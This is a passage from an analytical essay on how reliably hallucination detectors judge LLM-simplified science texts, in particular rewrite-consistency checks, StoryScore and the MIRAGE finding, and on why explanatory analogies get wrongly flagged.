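Using a second model is more promising, because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve detection by training a classifier on a second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer. The AUROC on self-consistent errors rose in every comparison, to between 0.79 and 0.93. The method requires labelled examples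 and access to both models' internal states, which few people checking a text will have.

### True claims that vary

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on several wordings of each question, with randomness switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. Two automatic checks removed paraphrases that altered the meaning, and human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning.

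GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but its results conflicted across paraphrases for 15.1% of the problems. It therefore solved at least 9% of the problems in the original wording but failed them in another. A very small model had the highest rate of conflict, 47.6%. On factual questions, the rates also include cases where a model answered one wording and declined to answer another, which is a milder inconsistency.

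Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this pattern prompt multiplicity, where different prompts produce about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. For Med-HALT, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the options. Each model's accuracy barely changed, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet five of the six models in their main results changed their answers to at least half of the questions, and the sixth changed its answers to 31%.

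This measure is strict, since a question counts if even one ordering produces a different answer. The models were also right only about 30% of the time, so many of the answers that changed were probably guesses. But some correct answers changed too. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, Ganesh and colleagues report accuracies of 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers were both correct and consistent.

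They recommend treating an unstable correct answer as cautiously as a wrong one, because another prompt might have produced an error. This makes sense for choosing a model, but someone checking a finished text has a different problem, since the correct answer is already on the page.

Some questions also have more than one right answer. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many people sit on a criminal jury. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four gets a low stability score even though it hasn't made anything up.

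### Do detectors respond to consistency or correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four detection scores, one of them adapted from SelfCheckGPT. For each of 16 models, they averaged each score separately for correct and incorrect answers, then tested whether the gap between the averages was reliable across the models. They repeated the comparison for answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed.

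Across three benchmarks, scores differed significantly (p below 0.05) between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in six. Ganesh and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". On one benchmark, the score adapted from SelfCheckGPT separated correct from incorrect answers more reliably than consistent from inconsistent ones (p = 0.001 against 0.058). A p-value is also a poor measure of how well a score would sort individual answers.

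Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, and none of the four scores reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. Errors on Med-HALT were more often random, and three of the four scores reliably separated right from wrong there. Whether a consistency check detects errors seems to depend on how persistent or random they are.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scientist QA, a test in which the errors are often confident. Each of its 2,925 questions gives a biographical description that fits two similar scientists, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to name the other. Given only the two names, current models got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

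Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. Hu and colleagues also asked about the two decisive facts separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting, 61% of the errors came on questions where it had answered both correctly. This is a problem for the idea that a model repeats what it has learned, since the model could state the facts and still chose the wrong person.

Hu and colleagues then ran several detectors on answers from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and the related method SeSE measure uncertainty in the model's answers. Three others use the model's internal states. MiniCheck compares the answer with the scientists' full profiles, and its contrastive version compares the two candidates with each other.

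| Detector | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, questions where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SeSE | 0.552 | 0.560 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Three detectors that read internal states | 0.569 to 0.657 | 0.573 to 0.730 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The three uncertainty-based methods did little better than guessing, while the contrastive version of MiniCheck was nearly perfect on the full set of questions.

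Hu and colleagues warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because only MiniCheck saw the profiles. But someone who has the source of a simplified text also has evidence to check against, and little reason to ignore it. The size of MiniCheck's advantage may not carry over to simplified texts, because every question in Scientist QA has a decisive fact, while a source often contains nothing about an added explanation.

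### The noise floor

Some variation comes from sampling alone. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o-mini's output back to it for 30 steps and clustered the final states by their embeddings. Without any interference, two runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Kaplanski calls this rate the stochastic floor and argues that detectors based on self-consistency should measure their own floor and subtract it.

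The 35% describes how far a long loop drifts, and Kaplanski did not grade any facts, so the figure doesn't apply to rewrite-consistency checks. To find the floor for a particular check, someone would run it on sentences a person has already confirmed and record how often they are missing from the rewrites.

Even a moderate floor can produce many false positives. Suppose that each of five versions omits a supported concept with probability q, independently of the others, and that the check flags any concept missing from three or more. The probability of a false positive is

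> P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The check wrongly flags 0.9% of supported concepts when q is 0.1, 5.8% when q is 0.2, and 23.5% when q is 0.35.

Subtracting a single floor from every hallucination score helps set the threshold, but it doesn't change the AUROC because the claims stay in the same order. Separate floors for different kinds of sentence would help more, because a paper's main finding will recur more often than a remark about its background. If the system retrieves documents, the floor also includes variation in which ones it retrieves. Ganesh and colleagues found that rewording a question could change which documents their system retrieved, and that this happened most often on the questions with unstable answers.

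### When rewriting changes the claim

Rewriting can also alter a claim in the same direction each time, and averaging over more versions will not remove that change. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes in how certain a statement sounds. In one of its examples, a radiology report gives lung disease as one possible explanation for what a scan shows, and a model's paraphrase states it as the cause.

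In one study, five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. The certainty changed in 37.5% to 64.0% of the paraphrased scientific findings, and in up to 75.3% when the models wrote in a newspaper style. It changed in 12.5% to 26.8% of the radiology sentences when the models simplified them for patients. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

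These judgments are somewhat subjective. Human annotators agreed only weakly with each other, but GPT-5.4-mini matched their average judgment better than a typical annotator did.

Switching off randomness made the distortion worse, so sampling did not cause it. Instructions to preserve the meaning and the certainty, and not to hallucinate, reduced the distortion rate for paraphrased findings only from 50.6% to 40.1%.

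A stability score could be higher for an error than for faithful wording. Suppose a source says a drug may cause headaches, and the simplified text says it does. If four of five fresh versions also drop "may", the overstatement scores 0.8 and passes. If the simplified text had kept "may", a check that requires mutual entailment would have matched it with only one of the five versions and flagged it.

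Rewriting in a chain, with each version made from the last, adds to the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences this way, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. A checker should therefore produce every version directly from the source.

### Reading a score

Consistency checks are still useful. They work without a reference text, and many need only the model's output. For errors that vary, the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 that Tan and colleagues found are good. Manakul and colleagues point out that checking facts against a database works only for facts the database covers. Checking against a source has the same limit, so a stability score may offer some evidence about a claim the source doesn't cover.

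A high score means that the model would probably write the claim again. The claim is therefore less likely to be an arbitrary guess, but it may still be a common misconception, an overstatement or an error copied from the text the model was rewriting. Important claims still need checking against the source or, if the source does not cover them, against another reliable reference.

A low score is a reason to read the versions before judging the claim. If the developer of the Transformer changes from researchers in Birmingham in one version to Toronto in another and Google in a third, the model was probably guessing, and the claim should be checked first. If the other versions leave the developer out, the score should be compared with the noise floor for similar sentences. If the claim goes missing no more often than confirmed sentences of the same kind, the omissions are not evidence that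 the model invented it.

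## The reported failure on stories made from research papers

Argese and colleagues report only briefly that a rewrite-consistency check wrongly flags analogies. Their paper is mainly about StoryScore, a score for stories that a language model writes from research papers. For its hallucination component, they tried six detectors and kept the one that checks only the names of people and organisations. They rejected MIRAGE, which they describe as a rewriting detector, because it flagged analogies and explanations for lay readers.

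### The stories and their readers

*SciTeller* (Argese, Sillano and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage system that wrote the stories. A model called the Splitter writes an outline, usually of five sections, each with a short title and a one- or two-sentence description. A larger model, the Storyteller, then writes the sections one at a time without seeing the whole paper. For each section, it receives the title and description, a profile of the intended reader, and the passages of the paper that a similarity search picks out as most relevant.

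The training data paired 62 papers on artificial intelligence in entertainment, accessibility and health with 190 stories that people had written about them for outlets such as Wired and MIT News. A model edited about 60% of the story sections before the Storyteller was trained on them.

The system writes for eight kinds of reader, which are the general public, students, journalists, policy makers, investors, professors, researchers and engineers. The profile for researchers and engineers specifies methods, datasets, results and limitations. The profile for the general public specifies simple language without jargon or equations, and one or two relatable examples or analogies.

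So stories for the general public contain analogies because the designers asked for them. The designers also told the Storyteller to rely only on entities and details in the passages it received. Read literally, the two instructions conflict, and a detector that enforces only the second will flag the analogies written to follow the first.

### Six detectors

Argese and colleagues describe the detectors and their main faults as follows:

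| Detector | How it works | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words | Flags any capitalised word that the paper lacks | Flags "AI" if the paper has only "Artificial Intelligence", and also plurals, possessives and capitalised metaphors |
| Names | Flags people and organisations that the paper lacks | Misses wrong scientific claims, invented datasets and unsupported causes |
| MIRAGE | Rewrites a passage several times and flags concepts that vanish or change | Flags analogies and lay rephrasings |
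| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Reads the paper and the story, then lists errors | Misses invented affiliations and flags names that the paper contains |
| GPT 5.1 as judge | Does the same | Flags harmless background that the paper lacks |
| Hybrid | Compares capitalised words, acronyms and numbers with retrieved parts of the paper | Produces mostly false positives, and its threshold is unstable |

The two judges failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B misread the material and flagged details as invented when they were in the paper. GPT 5.1 came closer to human judgment but was too strict, rejecting additions merely because the paper didn't mention them. Argese and colleagues make much the same complaint about MIRAGE, though GPT 5.1 compared the story directly with the paper and rewrote nothing.

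The names check uses SpaCy, a standard language-processing library, to find people and organisations in the story and in the paper. Its score is

> no hallucination = 1 − (names in the story that the paper lacks) / (all names in the story)

On the four sentences about the Transformer, this check's results would match the teacher's judgments. It would flag the University of Birmingham in S4 and pass the restatement, the background and the analogy, since none of them names a person or an organisation. The match is partly luck, because the false sentence "It relies on recurrence" names no one either and would also pass. The check would also flag a true sentence crediting researchers at Google if the paper never mentioned Google, and it would miss a false credit to the university if the paper mentioned it anywhere, perhaps as someone else's employer.

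The score also depends on how many other names a story contains. A story with one invented university scores 0.5 if it has two names in total and 0.95 if it has twenty, although it gives readers the same false belief either way.

Argese and colleagues limited the check to people and organisations because invented authors and affiliations were the most frequent hallucinations they found when they read the stories. That may be right, but invented names are also the easiest errors to notice. A reader has to know the paper well to spot a wrong causal claim, so Argese and colleagues may have undercounted those errors, which this check also misses.

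### How far the MIRAGE finding goes

According to Argese and colleagues, MIRAGE "consistently and incorrectly" flagged explanatory metaphors, such as introducing a system by comparing it with a familiar process that the paper doesn't describe. It did the same with rephrasing for non-experts, such as replacing a technical term with a more general description.

Argese and colleagues compare the six detectors by manual inspection and give no false-positive rate for any of them. A few clear cases can show that a detector sometimes flags a good analogy, but not how often it does, or whether it wrongly flags analogies more often than other sentences.

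Suppose a set of stories contains 50 sound analogies and 1,000 other acceptable sentences, and a detector flags 40 of the analogies, or 80%. If it also flags 50 of the other sentences, or 5%, analogies are a special problem that someone could handle separately. If it flags 700 of the others, or 70%, the detector is useless for this kind of text. A person who looked only at the flagged analogies would see the same 40 in both cases.

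Someone also has to decide which flags are wrong. Argese and colleagues end their paper by calling for a new definition of hallucination that separates acceptable abstraction from factual distortion, which suggests they had no exact rule for judging MIRAGE's flags. Some of the flags may have been correct, since lay rephrasings can distort a finding, as Belem and colleagues showed for statements of certainty.

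The system's analogies also varied in quality. *SciTeller* includes a review of 12 stories from four versions of the system. The versions without a fine-tuned Storyteller repeatedly used simplistic metaphors, even for expert readers. One compared a technical framework to "a smart coloring assistant". A comparison like that may be childish without being false, so inspectors could disagree about whether it is harmless or misleading, and therefore about whether MIRAGE was right to flag it.

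The description of MIRAGE also leaves out the number of rewrites, the threshold, and whether the model rewrote the finished story or produced new versions from the paper. In the Transformer example, the invented university got a perfect stability score with one of these two methods and a very low score with the other.

### What MIRAGE does

The finding has a more basic problem. Argese and colleagues cite *MIRAGE* (Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues, 2025) as their source for MIRAGE. Its abstract describes MIRAGE as an open-source Python library that re-implements existing hallucination metrics, because the original programs are often unavailable or hard to reproduce. The metrics it names are FactCC, QAGS, FEQA and FactAcc. Three of the paper's four authors also devised the error scheme for simplified text that counts some additions as clarifications.

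Neither the abstract nor the shorter one that Vendeville and colleagues published in French and English in 2026 mentions rewriting a passage or measuring stability between versions. All four metrics compare a text with a reference and need no further versions of the text.

**FactCC** is a classifier that labels a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the source document. Its developers created the training examples automatically from sentences in news articles, making some inconsistent by, for example, swapping a name or number or adding a negation.

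In QAGS, one model writes questions about a summary, and a second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score rises with the overlap between the two answers.

**FEQA** also uses questions, but it first chooses the answer, a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence. It then turns the rest of the sentence into a question and tests whether a model that reads the source gives the same answer.

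**FactAcc** compares fact triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*. It keeps only the generated triples whose subject and relation also occur in a reference text, then calculates the share of them that match the reference completely:

> FactAcc = (kept triples that match the reference) / (all kept triples)

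If the reference gives Brad Pitt's birth year as 1963 and the generated summary gives 1961, the subject and relation match but the year doesn't, so the FactAcc score is 0. The reference in this example is a correct summary, not the document that the model summarised. FactAcc therefore compares the generated summary with its source only if the source is the reference.

The four metrics would treat an analogy differently. S3 compares the Transformer to a person reading, so FEQA might hide "a reader" and generate a question about what the Transformer is like. The one-sentence source doesn't contain that answer, so the analogy would score badly, and QAGS could fail it in the same way. FactAcc would probably not count the analogy, because the source contains no triple about what the Transformer resembles. It would also not count the invented university in S4, because the source doesn't name a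 developer. FactCC's result is harder to predict, because it was trained on altered and unaltered news sentences and an analogy resembles neither.

The mismatch may arise because the library has a rewriting function that its abstract omits, or because Argese and colleagues added a rewriting step of their own, cited the wrong tool, or misunderstood how the library works. Their code is public, so the simplest way to find out is to check what its MIRAGE step runs.

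Argese and colleagues' explanation of the false flags is indirect evidence of source comparison. They blame a standard of literal grounding and point to comparisons in the story that the source paper does not explicitly describe. This explanation concerns how the story relates to its source, while a stability score measures how the versions relate to each other.

The question remains unsettled, but the study is reasonable evidence that literal grounding penalises analogies, particularly since GPT 5.1 made similar mistakes when it compared each story with its paper. It is much weaker evidence that rewriting penalises them, because if the flags came from source comparison, the study didn't test rewriting at all. Someone who read it as a warning against rewriting and switched to QAGS or a strict judge could get the same false positives.

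### StoryScore as a replacement

Having found no satisfactory detector, Argese and colleagues gave hallucination a small part in a broader score. StoryScore is a weighted sum of six components, each between 0 and 1:

> StoryScore = 0.3 × context recall + 0.2 × BERTScore + 0.2 × prompt cleanliness + 0.1 × title coverage + 0.1 × no redundancy + 0.1 × no hallucination

BERTScore uses contextual embeddings to match each token in the story with the most similar token in the paper, and vice versa. "Prompt cleanliness" falls when instructions or formatting code leak into the story. "Title coverage" compares the story's section titles with those in the outline. "No redundancy" falls when a three-word phrase keeps recurring. The "no hallucination" metric is the names check.

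Context recall has the largest weight. It is the share of the paper's distinct words, leaving out common ones such as "the", that also occur in the story:

> context recall = (distinct words in both the story and the paper) / (distinct words in the paper)

This component gives a story a higher score for keeping the paper's vocabulary, which a simplifier tries to replace. The one-sentence source about the Transformer has seven words after common words are excluded: Transformer, language, model, built, attention, recurrence and convolution. S1 restates the source faithfully but uses none of these words, so its context recall is 0. A copy of the source scores 1, and so does the false sentence "The Transformer is a language model built on recurrence, without attention or convolution", because it has the same words in a different order.

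Replacing technical wording with an analogy lowers context recall, but adding an analogy doesn't, since the paper's words in the rest of the story still count. Argese and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may penalise aggressive simplification, and that a high value also indicates vocabulary less suited to readers with little expertise. They accepted this to keep the measure simple and stable. But context recall's weight in StoryScore makes the penalty substantial. If plainer wording lowered context recall from 0.47 to 0.37, StoryScore would fall by 0.03. A story would lose as much through the names check if an extra 30% of its names were invented.

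A story loses only 0.1 from its total even if all its names are invented, and using a third more of the paper's vocabulary would offset the loss.

The main result is a comparison on 76 stories, between the system with its original pre-trained models and the same system after fine-tuning. StoryScore rose from 0.560 to 0.787. Multiplying the change in each component by its weight gives its share of the rise:

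| Component | Weight | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Effect on StoryScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 0.3 | 0.390 | 0.472 | +0.025 |
| BERTScore | 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.815 | +0.007 |
| Prompt cleanliness | 0.2 | 0.011 | 1.000 | +0.198 |
| Title coverage | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.998 | +0.001 |
| No redundancy | 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.903 | +0.001 |
| No hallucination | 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.925 | −0.003 |

Prompt cleanliness accounts for about 0.198 of the 0.227 difference, or 87%. The pre-trained stories were full of leaked instructions. In one excerpt, a sentence about medical images runs straight into an order to rewrite the text for the general public. Leaked instructions make a story unusable, so removing them is a real improvement, but it has little to do with whether the content is accurate. With perfect cleanliness and everything else unchanged, the pre-trained system would have scored about 0.757.

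The names check score fell from 0.957 to 0.925, which means the average share of unsupported names rose from 4.3% to 7.5%. This decline isn't visible in the total, which improved substantially.

*SciTeller* reports that fine-tuning consistently reduced hallucinations in a smaller test with three papers, but the scores are mixed. Fine-tuning the Storyteller raised the no-hallucination score with either Splitter, from 0.926 to 0.962 and from 0.958 to 1.000. Fine-tuning the Splitter lowered it in both comparisons, from 1.000 to 0.962 and from 0.958 to 0.926. With only three stories per version, a few names could account for any of these differences, so the result on 76 stories deserves more weight.

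The no-redundancy figures are also odd. By the published formula, a score of 0.903 means that one three-word phrase makes up nearly 10% of the three-word sequences in a story, or about 48 occurrences in a story of 500 words. Argese and colleagues describe the fine-tuned stories as controlled and readable, so the program probably calculated something slightly different from the formula.

The evidence that StoryScore agrees with human readers is thin. Argese and colleagues adjusted the weights by hand to make the total match their own assessment of the stories, and then found that the two were consistent. On a poster about the study, they describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient, and they list validation against human judgment as future work.

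The fine-tuned system also had an advantage in the comparison because the score used to rate it had also been used in its training. According to *SciTeller*, training of the Storyteller ended once StoryScore stopped improving, which is a common technique. *SciTeller* also acknowledges that the two versions with unusable stories still got relatively high StoryScores, 0.594 and 0.559 in the test with three papers.

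StoryScore may still help a developer notice that a new version of a system has started leaking instructions or repeating itself. It is of little use for checking a single simplified text, because it doesn't distinguish a sound analogy from a false claim, and its one component for detecting invented content checks only names.

### Would a stronger judge do better?

The study's judges are the part most likely to be outdated. Qwen2.5-7B was already a small model at the time, and companies have since released models stronger than GPT 5.1. A better model should make fewer of Qwen's mistakes, such as reporting that a name is missing from a paper that contains it.

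Strong models can be good at finding errors when they have a reliable record to check against. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) evaluated 29 models using the author's own biography as the ground truth. Frontier models acting as judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations. But while a false statement about someone's life usually conflicts with the record, a good analogy is absent from the paper without contradicting it.

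GPT 5.1 was reportedly too strict, and a more capable model may have the same problem. Argese and colleagues gave their judges the paper as context and asked them to judge the story's faithfulness. A stronger model that took the request literally would still have reason to flag the background in S2 and the analogy in S3, because the paper contains neither.

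## Why an analogy fails the check

An analogy can fail a rewriting test or a comparison with the source, and fixing one failure does not fix the other. Either test could have produced the flags that Argese and colleagues reported. A writer can choose among many analogies, so the original one may not reappear when a model writes the passage again. The source also never mentions the familiar thing used in the analogy, so a detector that looks for it there finds nothing.

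### When the comparison changes between versions

S3 in the Transformer example compares attention to a reader who sees the whole sentence at once and looks hardest at the words that matter. Suppose that the finished text contains S3 and the invented S4 (researchers at the University of Birmingham developed it), and that a model simplifies the one-sentence source five more times. These results are illustrative:

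| Fresh version | Comparison for attention | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reader | University of Birmingham |
| 2 | A spotlight | None given |
| 3 | A conductor | University of Toronto |
| 4 | A messenger | None given |
| 5 | None, only a plain statement | Google |
| Stability score of the finished text's version | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Both sentences have a hallucination score of 0.8, so a check with a threshold of 0.5 flags both. No threshold can separate them, because their scores are identical.

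The versions contradict each other about who developed the Transformer but not about what attention is like, and the score doesn't reflect this difference between the two columns. A team in Birmingham and a team in Toronto can't each have developed it alone, but attention can be like a reader in one respect and like a conductor in another. A check that counted contradictions instead of absences would not flag the analogy. However, it would also pass any invented claim that the other versions leave out, and such omissions are likely here because the source doesn't name a developer.

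Real models may vary less than this. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a candle in 2.3%. If five fresh versions followed these shares independently, a river would recur in at least three of them about 95% of the time, and a candle almost never would. Yet a candle burning down is a good image for time running out. The check therefore favours clichés, because an analogy's stability score largely measures how common the comparison is.

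Rewording the request may not change the analogy. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, gives examples of single models that compare time to a river under several wordings of the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that the responses form two clusters, but they agree that the river dominates. They also found that, of the 12 topics they tried, time produced the least variety within each model.

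In a broader test, *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) also found limited variety. They had ten models write ten analogies for each of a large set of sentences. Even when the prompt asked for diversity, the ten analogies fell into only about two subject groups on average. Suppose that analogies in explanations of research papers, which the study did not cover, also fall into two groups, and that the groups are equally common. An analogy from one group would then recur in half of the versions on average, and a check with five versions would flag it half the time. This assumes that the check matches analogies by subject. A check that matches wording would not match a reader with a conductor, even though both are people at work.

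All of this applies to versions that a model writes from the source. If it rewrites the finished text instead, the result depends on the instruction. These scores are illustrative too:

| What the model does | s(S3) | s(S4) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifies the source afresh | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rewords the finished text | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cuts the finished text down to its facts | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Rewrites that stay close to the original wording keep both the analogy's reader and the invented university. A model that keeps only the facts may drop the reader from every rewrite as decoration but keep the university, because it looks like a fact. The check then flags the useful analogy and passes the false claim. The analogy doesn't score higher than the invention in any of the three cases.

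Actual rewrites would be messier. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, had the language model Command R+ turn metaphorical sentences into literal ones. Command R+ left some metaphors in and added others, such as spring having "arrived". It also changed some meanings. For example, a woman described as Chanel's muse became a model. An analogy might therefore remain in some rewrites, disappear from others and become a different claim in the rest, even when the instruction is the same.

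### When the source does not contain the comparison

The Transformer source does not mention a reader, so even if S3 recurred in all five versions, an entailment check, a question about the reader and a search for a matching fact triple would all find no support for it.

The source supports part of S3. Without the comparison to a reader, S3 still conveys that the Transformer takes in all the words together and gives some of them more weight than others. Someone who knows the terms can infer both points from "attention, without recurrence". But the detector tests the whole sentence, including the comparison.

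*Averaging Bias* (2026) contains a typical strict prompt for judging summaries. The judge may accept a sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and must reject the sentence when in doubt. The prompt allows paraphrase, but S3 goes beyond paraphrase because it adds a person who isn't in the source. A judge following this prompt would have good grounds to reject S3.

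A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how far a sentence departs from the source. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) criticizes FactCC for this, because its two labels can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication. S3 and S4 would probably get the same label.

Good teaching analogies are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to look unlike their targets. In its prompt for generating analogies, *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) specifies that the objects in the analogy should have as little similarity as possible to those in the scientific concept, while the relations should be highly similar. An analogy written this way will share few words with the source, so the better it meets this standard, the worse it will do on any test that depends on shared vocabulary.

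Argese and colleagues report a clear case that involves no rewriting. One story introduces HERMES, a framework for outlining structures in medical images, by comparing it to Hermes, the swift messenger god. Their hybrid detector wrongly flagged the comparison. The same story expands FM as "flash memory" when it stands for foundation models, and the detector missed this error.

### How entailment models handle figurative language

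Many detectors use an entailment model to compare two statements, so some false positives could come from the model misunderstanding figures of speech. Two datasets test this in opposite directions. *FLUTE* (Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a figurative statement follows from a literal one or contradicts it. For example, if an assembly hall is hot and moist, it follows that the hall is like a steam sauna. *IMPLI* (Stowe, Utama and Gurevych, 2022) mostly tests whether a literal statement follows from a figurative one.

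A rewrite-consistency check requires the model to infer figurative statements from plain ones and the reverse. If the finished text contains an analogy and a fresh version makes the point plainly, the model has to infer the figurative statement from the plain one. If only the fresh version contains the analogy, it has to do the opposite. Comparing a story with its source usually resembles the test in *FLUTE*, because the paper is literal and the story is figurative.

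| Test | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Literal to figurative, similes | T5 trained on ordinary sentence pairs | 61.2% |
| Literal to figurative, metaphors | The same | 81.8% |
| Literal to figurative, idioms | The same | 84.8% |
| Figurative to literal, correct readings of metaphors | RoBERTa-large trained on ordinary sentence pairs | 87.1% |
| Figurative to literal, wrong readings of metaphors | The same | 84.0% |
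| Figurative to literal, correct readings of idioms | The same | 88.9% |
| Figurative to literal, wrong readings of idioms | The same | 34.8% |

(The figures for RoBERTa-large are for pairs that annotators wrote by hand.)

The simile result matters most here because S3 is a comparison with "like". The model's 61.2% accuracy on similes is poor, since guessing would score about 50%. Training the same model on figurative examples raised that accuracy only to 62.8%.

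The last row shows the opposite mistake. "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" does not imply that she kicked the bucket on the right, but RoBERTa-large accepted most inferences of this kind. Stowe and colleagues found that it tended to accept sentence pairs that shared many words, whether or not the inference was correct. A detector with this tendency would reject a sound analogy in new words and accept an error that reuses the source's words.

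Larger models do much better. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested seven models on metaphors from five datasets. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92.1% when its prompt explained the task and gave examples. It reached 95.0% on *IMPLI* and 87.5% on *FLUTE*, the only dataset where the metaphor was always in the statement under test.

Accuracy fell when they replaced the metaphors with literal paraphrases, to 87.6% on *IMPLI*, for example. They conclude that word overlap and sentence length matter more than whether the language is metaphorical. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate overlap, because some of the paraphrases changed the correct answer. The comparison between datasets is also unclear. The one with naturally written sentences needed by far the most character edits to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, yet Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.5% on it, its third-best result. (Its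 sentences are also about twice as long, which inflates the count.)

In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize both explicit and implied entailments. An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar, while an implied one also requires reasoning, world knowledge, conversational sense or an understanding of figurative language. The researchers trained T5-XXL separately on four standard datasets. The four resulting models accepted 90.5% to 98.3% of explicit entailments but only 50.0% to 71.4% of implied ones. After training on the paper's own examples, T5-XXL classified 88.5% of the implied ones correctly, so much of the weakness came from the training data.

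Most of these examples concern conversations and social situations, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to formal prose. Still, the category fits simplified text well. Even the plain restatement S1 (it does not read a sentence one word after another) is an implied entailment, because it follows only for someone who knows what recurrence is.

None of these experiments quite covers an explanatory analogy. A steam sauna is just a vivid way to describe a hot, moist hall, whereas a reader of S3 has to work out how a language model resembles a person. *FLUTE* also has no neutral label, so its tests don't check whether a figurative statement simply lacks support. *IdioLink* (2026) introduced a benchmark because it was still unclear whether language models can reliably match figurative, literal and paraphrased expressions of the same meaning.

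Better comprehension might not remove the flag anyway, since the source still wouldn't entail anything about a reader.

### Plainer words for technical terms

Argese and colleagues also reported flags on wording for non-experts. Suppose that the finished text calls the Transformer a computer program, where the source has "a language model". Five fresh versions call it a language model, an AI system, a computer program, a kind of software and a writing tool. The stability score of "a computer program" depends on the matching rule:

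| Rule | Versions that match | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| The version uses the same words | Computer program | 0.2 |
| Each term entails the other | Computer program, kind of software | 0.4 |
| The version's term entails "computer program" | All except writing tool | 0.8 |

The first two rules produce a flag and the third does not, so this instability comes mostly from the matching rule. Switching to the third rule does not remove the flag on S3, because a sentence about a spotlight or a conductor does not entail one about a reader.

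Broader wording also has better support than an analogy. The source entails "a computer program" once the checker adds the fact that language models are programs. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow paraphrases, broader terms and reasonable implications if the original meaning supports them. They also allow a more specific term if the information stays the same, which is riskier because "a painkiller" does not entail "ibuprofen".

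A broader term can still make a claim false. If a source reports that a drug helps people with type 2 diabetes, "helps people with diabetes" extends the finding to type 1. Describing what something is in broader terms only loses detail, but using a broader word for the patients in a study makes a larger claim. A flag on the diabetes sentence would be correct, so a checker shouldn't dismiss every flag on lay wording as a known false positive.

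### The argument behind the flag

The reasoning of a rewrite-consistency check has four steps:

1. What the source grounds recurs in fresh versions.
2. So what does not recur is ungrounded.
3. What is ungrounded is a hallucination.
4. So what does not recur is a hallucination.

Step 2 is only step 1 turned around, so the argument rests on steps 1 and 3. Which of them an analogy breaks depends on what "grounded" means:

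| Meaning of "grounded" | Is S3 grounded? | Step that S3 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The source states or entails the sentence as worded | No | Step 3, because S3 is ungrounded but not a hallucination |
| The source supports the relations that the sentence conveys | Yes | Step 1, because S3 is grounded but does not recur |

The argument fails under both meanings of "grounded", but it looks convincing because the word can change meaning partway through. Step 1 is most plausible for what the source states outright, while step 3 is most plausible for sentences whose content the source doesn't support in any form. Even then, step 3 has exceptions, such as the true background in S2 that earlier recurrent networks processed the words in order.

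Steps that describe only tendencies can be enough for a score when most sentences fit the pattern. Wang and colleagues treat instability as a sign of hallucination in question answering because they expect consistent answers there. When they prompted a model for 1,000 stories with a happy tone, the uncertainty score was 0.037 for "happy tone" and 7.216 for "sad tone". The tone was stable because the prompt fixed it. A source fixes the facts in a similar way, but it leaves the writer free to choose a comparison, so the score can't rely on such a tendency for analogies.

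A source comparison doesn't use step 1 at all, but if it keeps step 3, it will still flag S3.

### What the repairs let through

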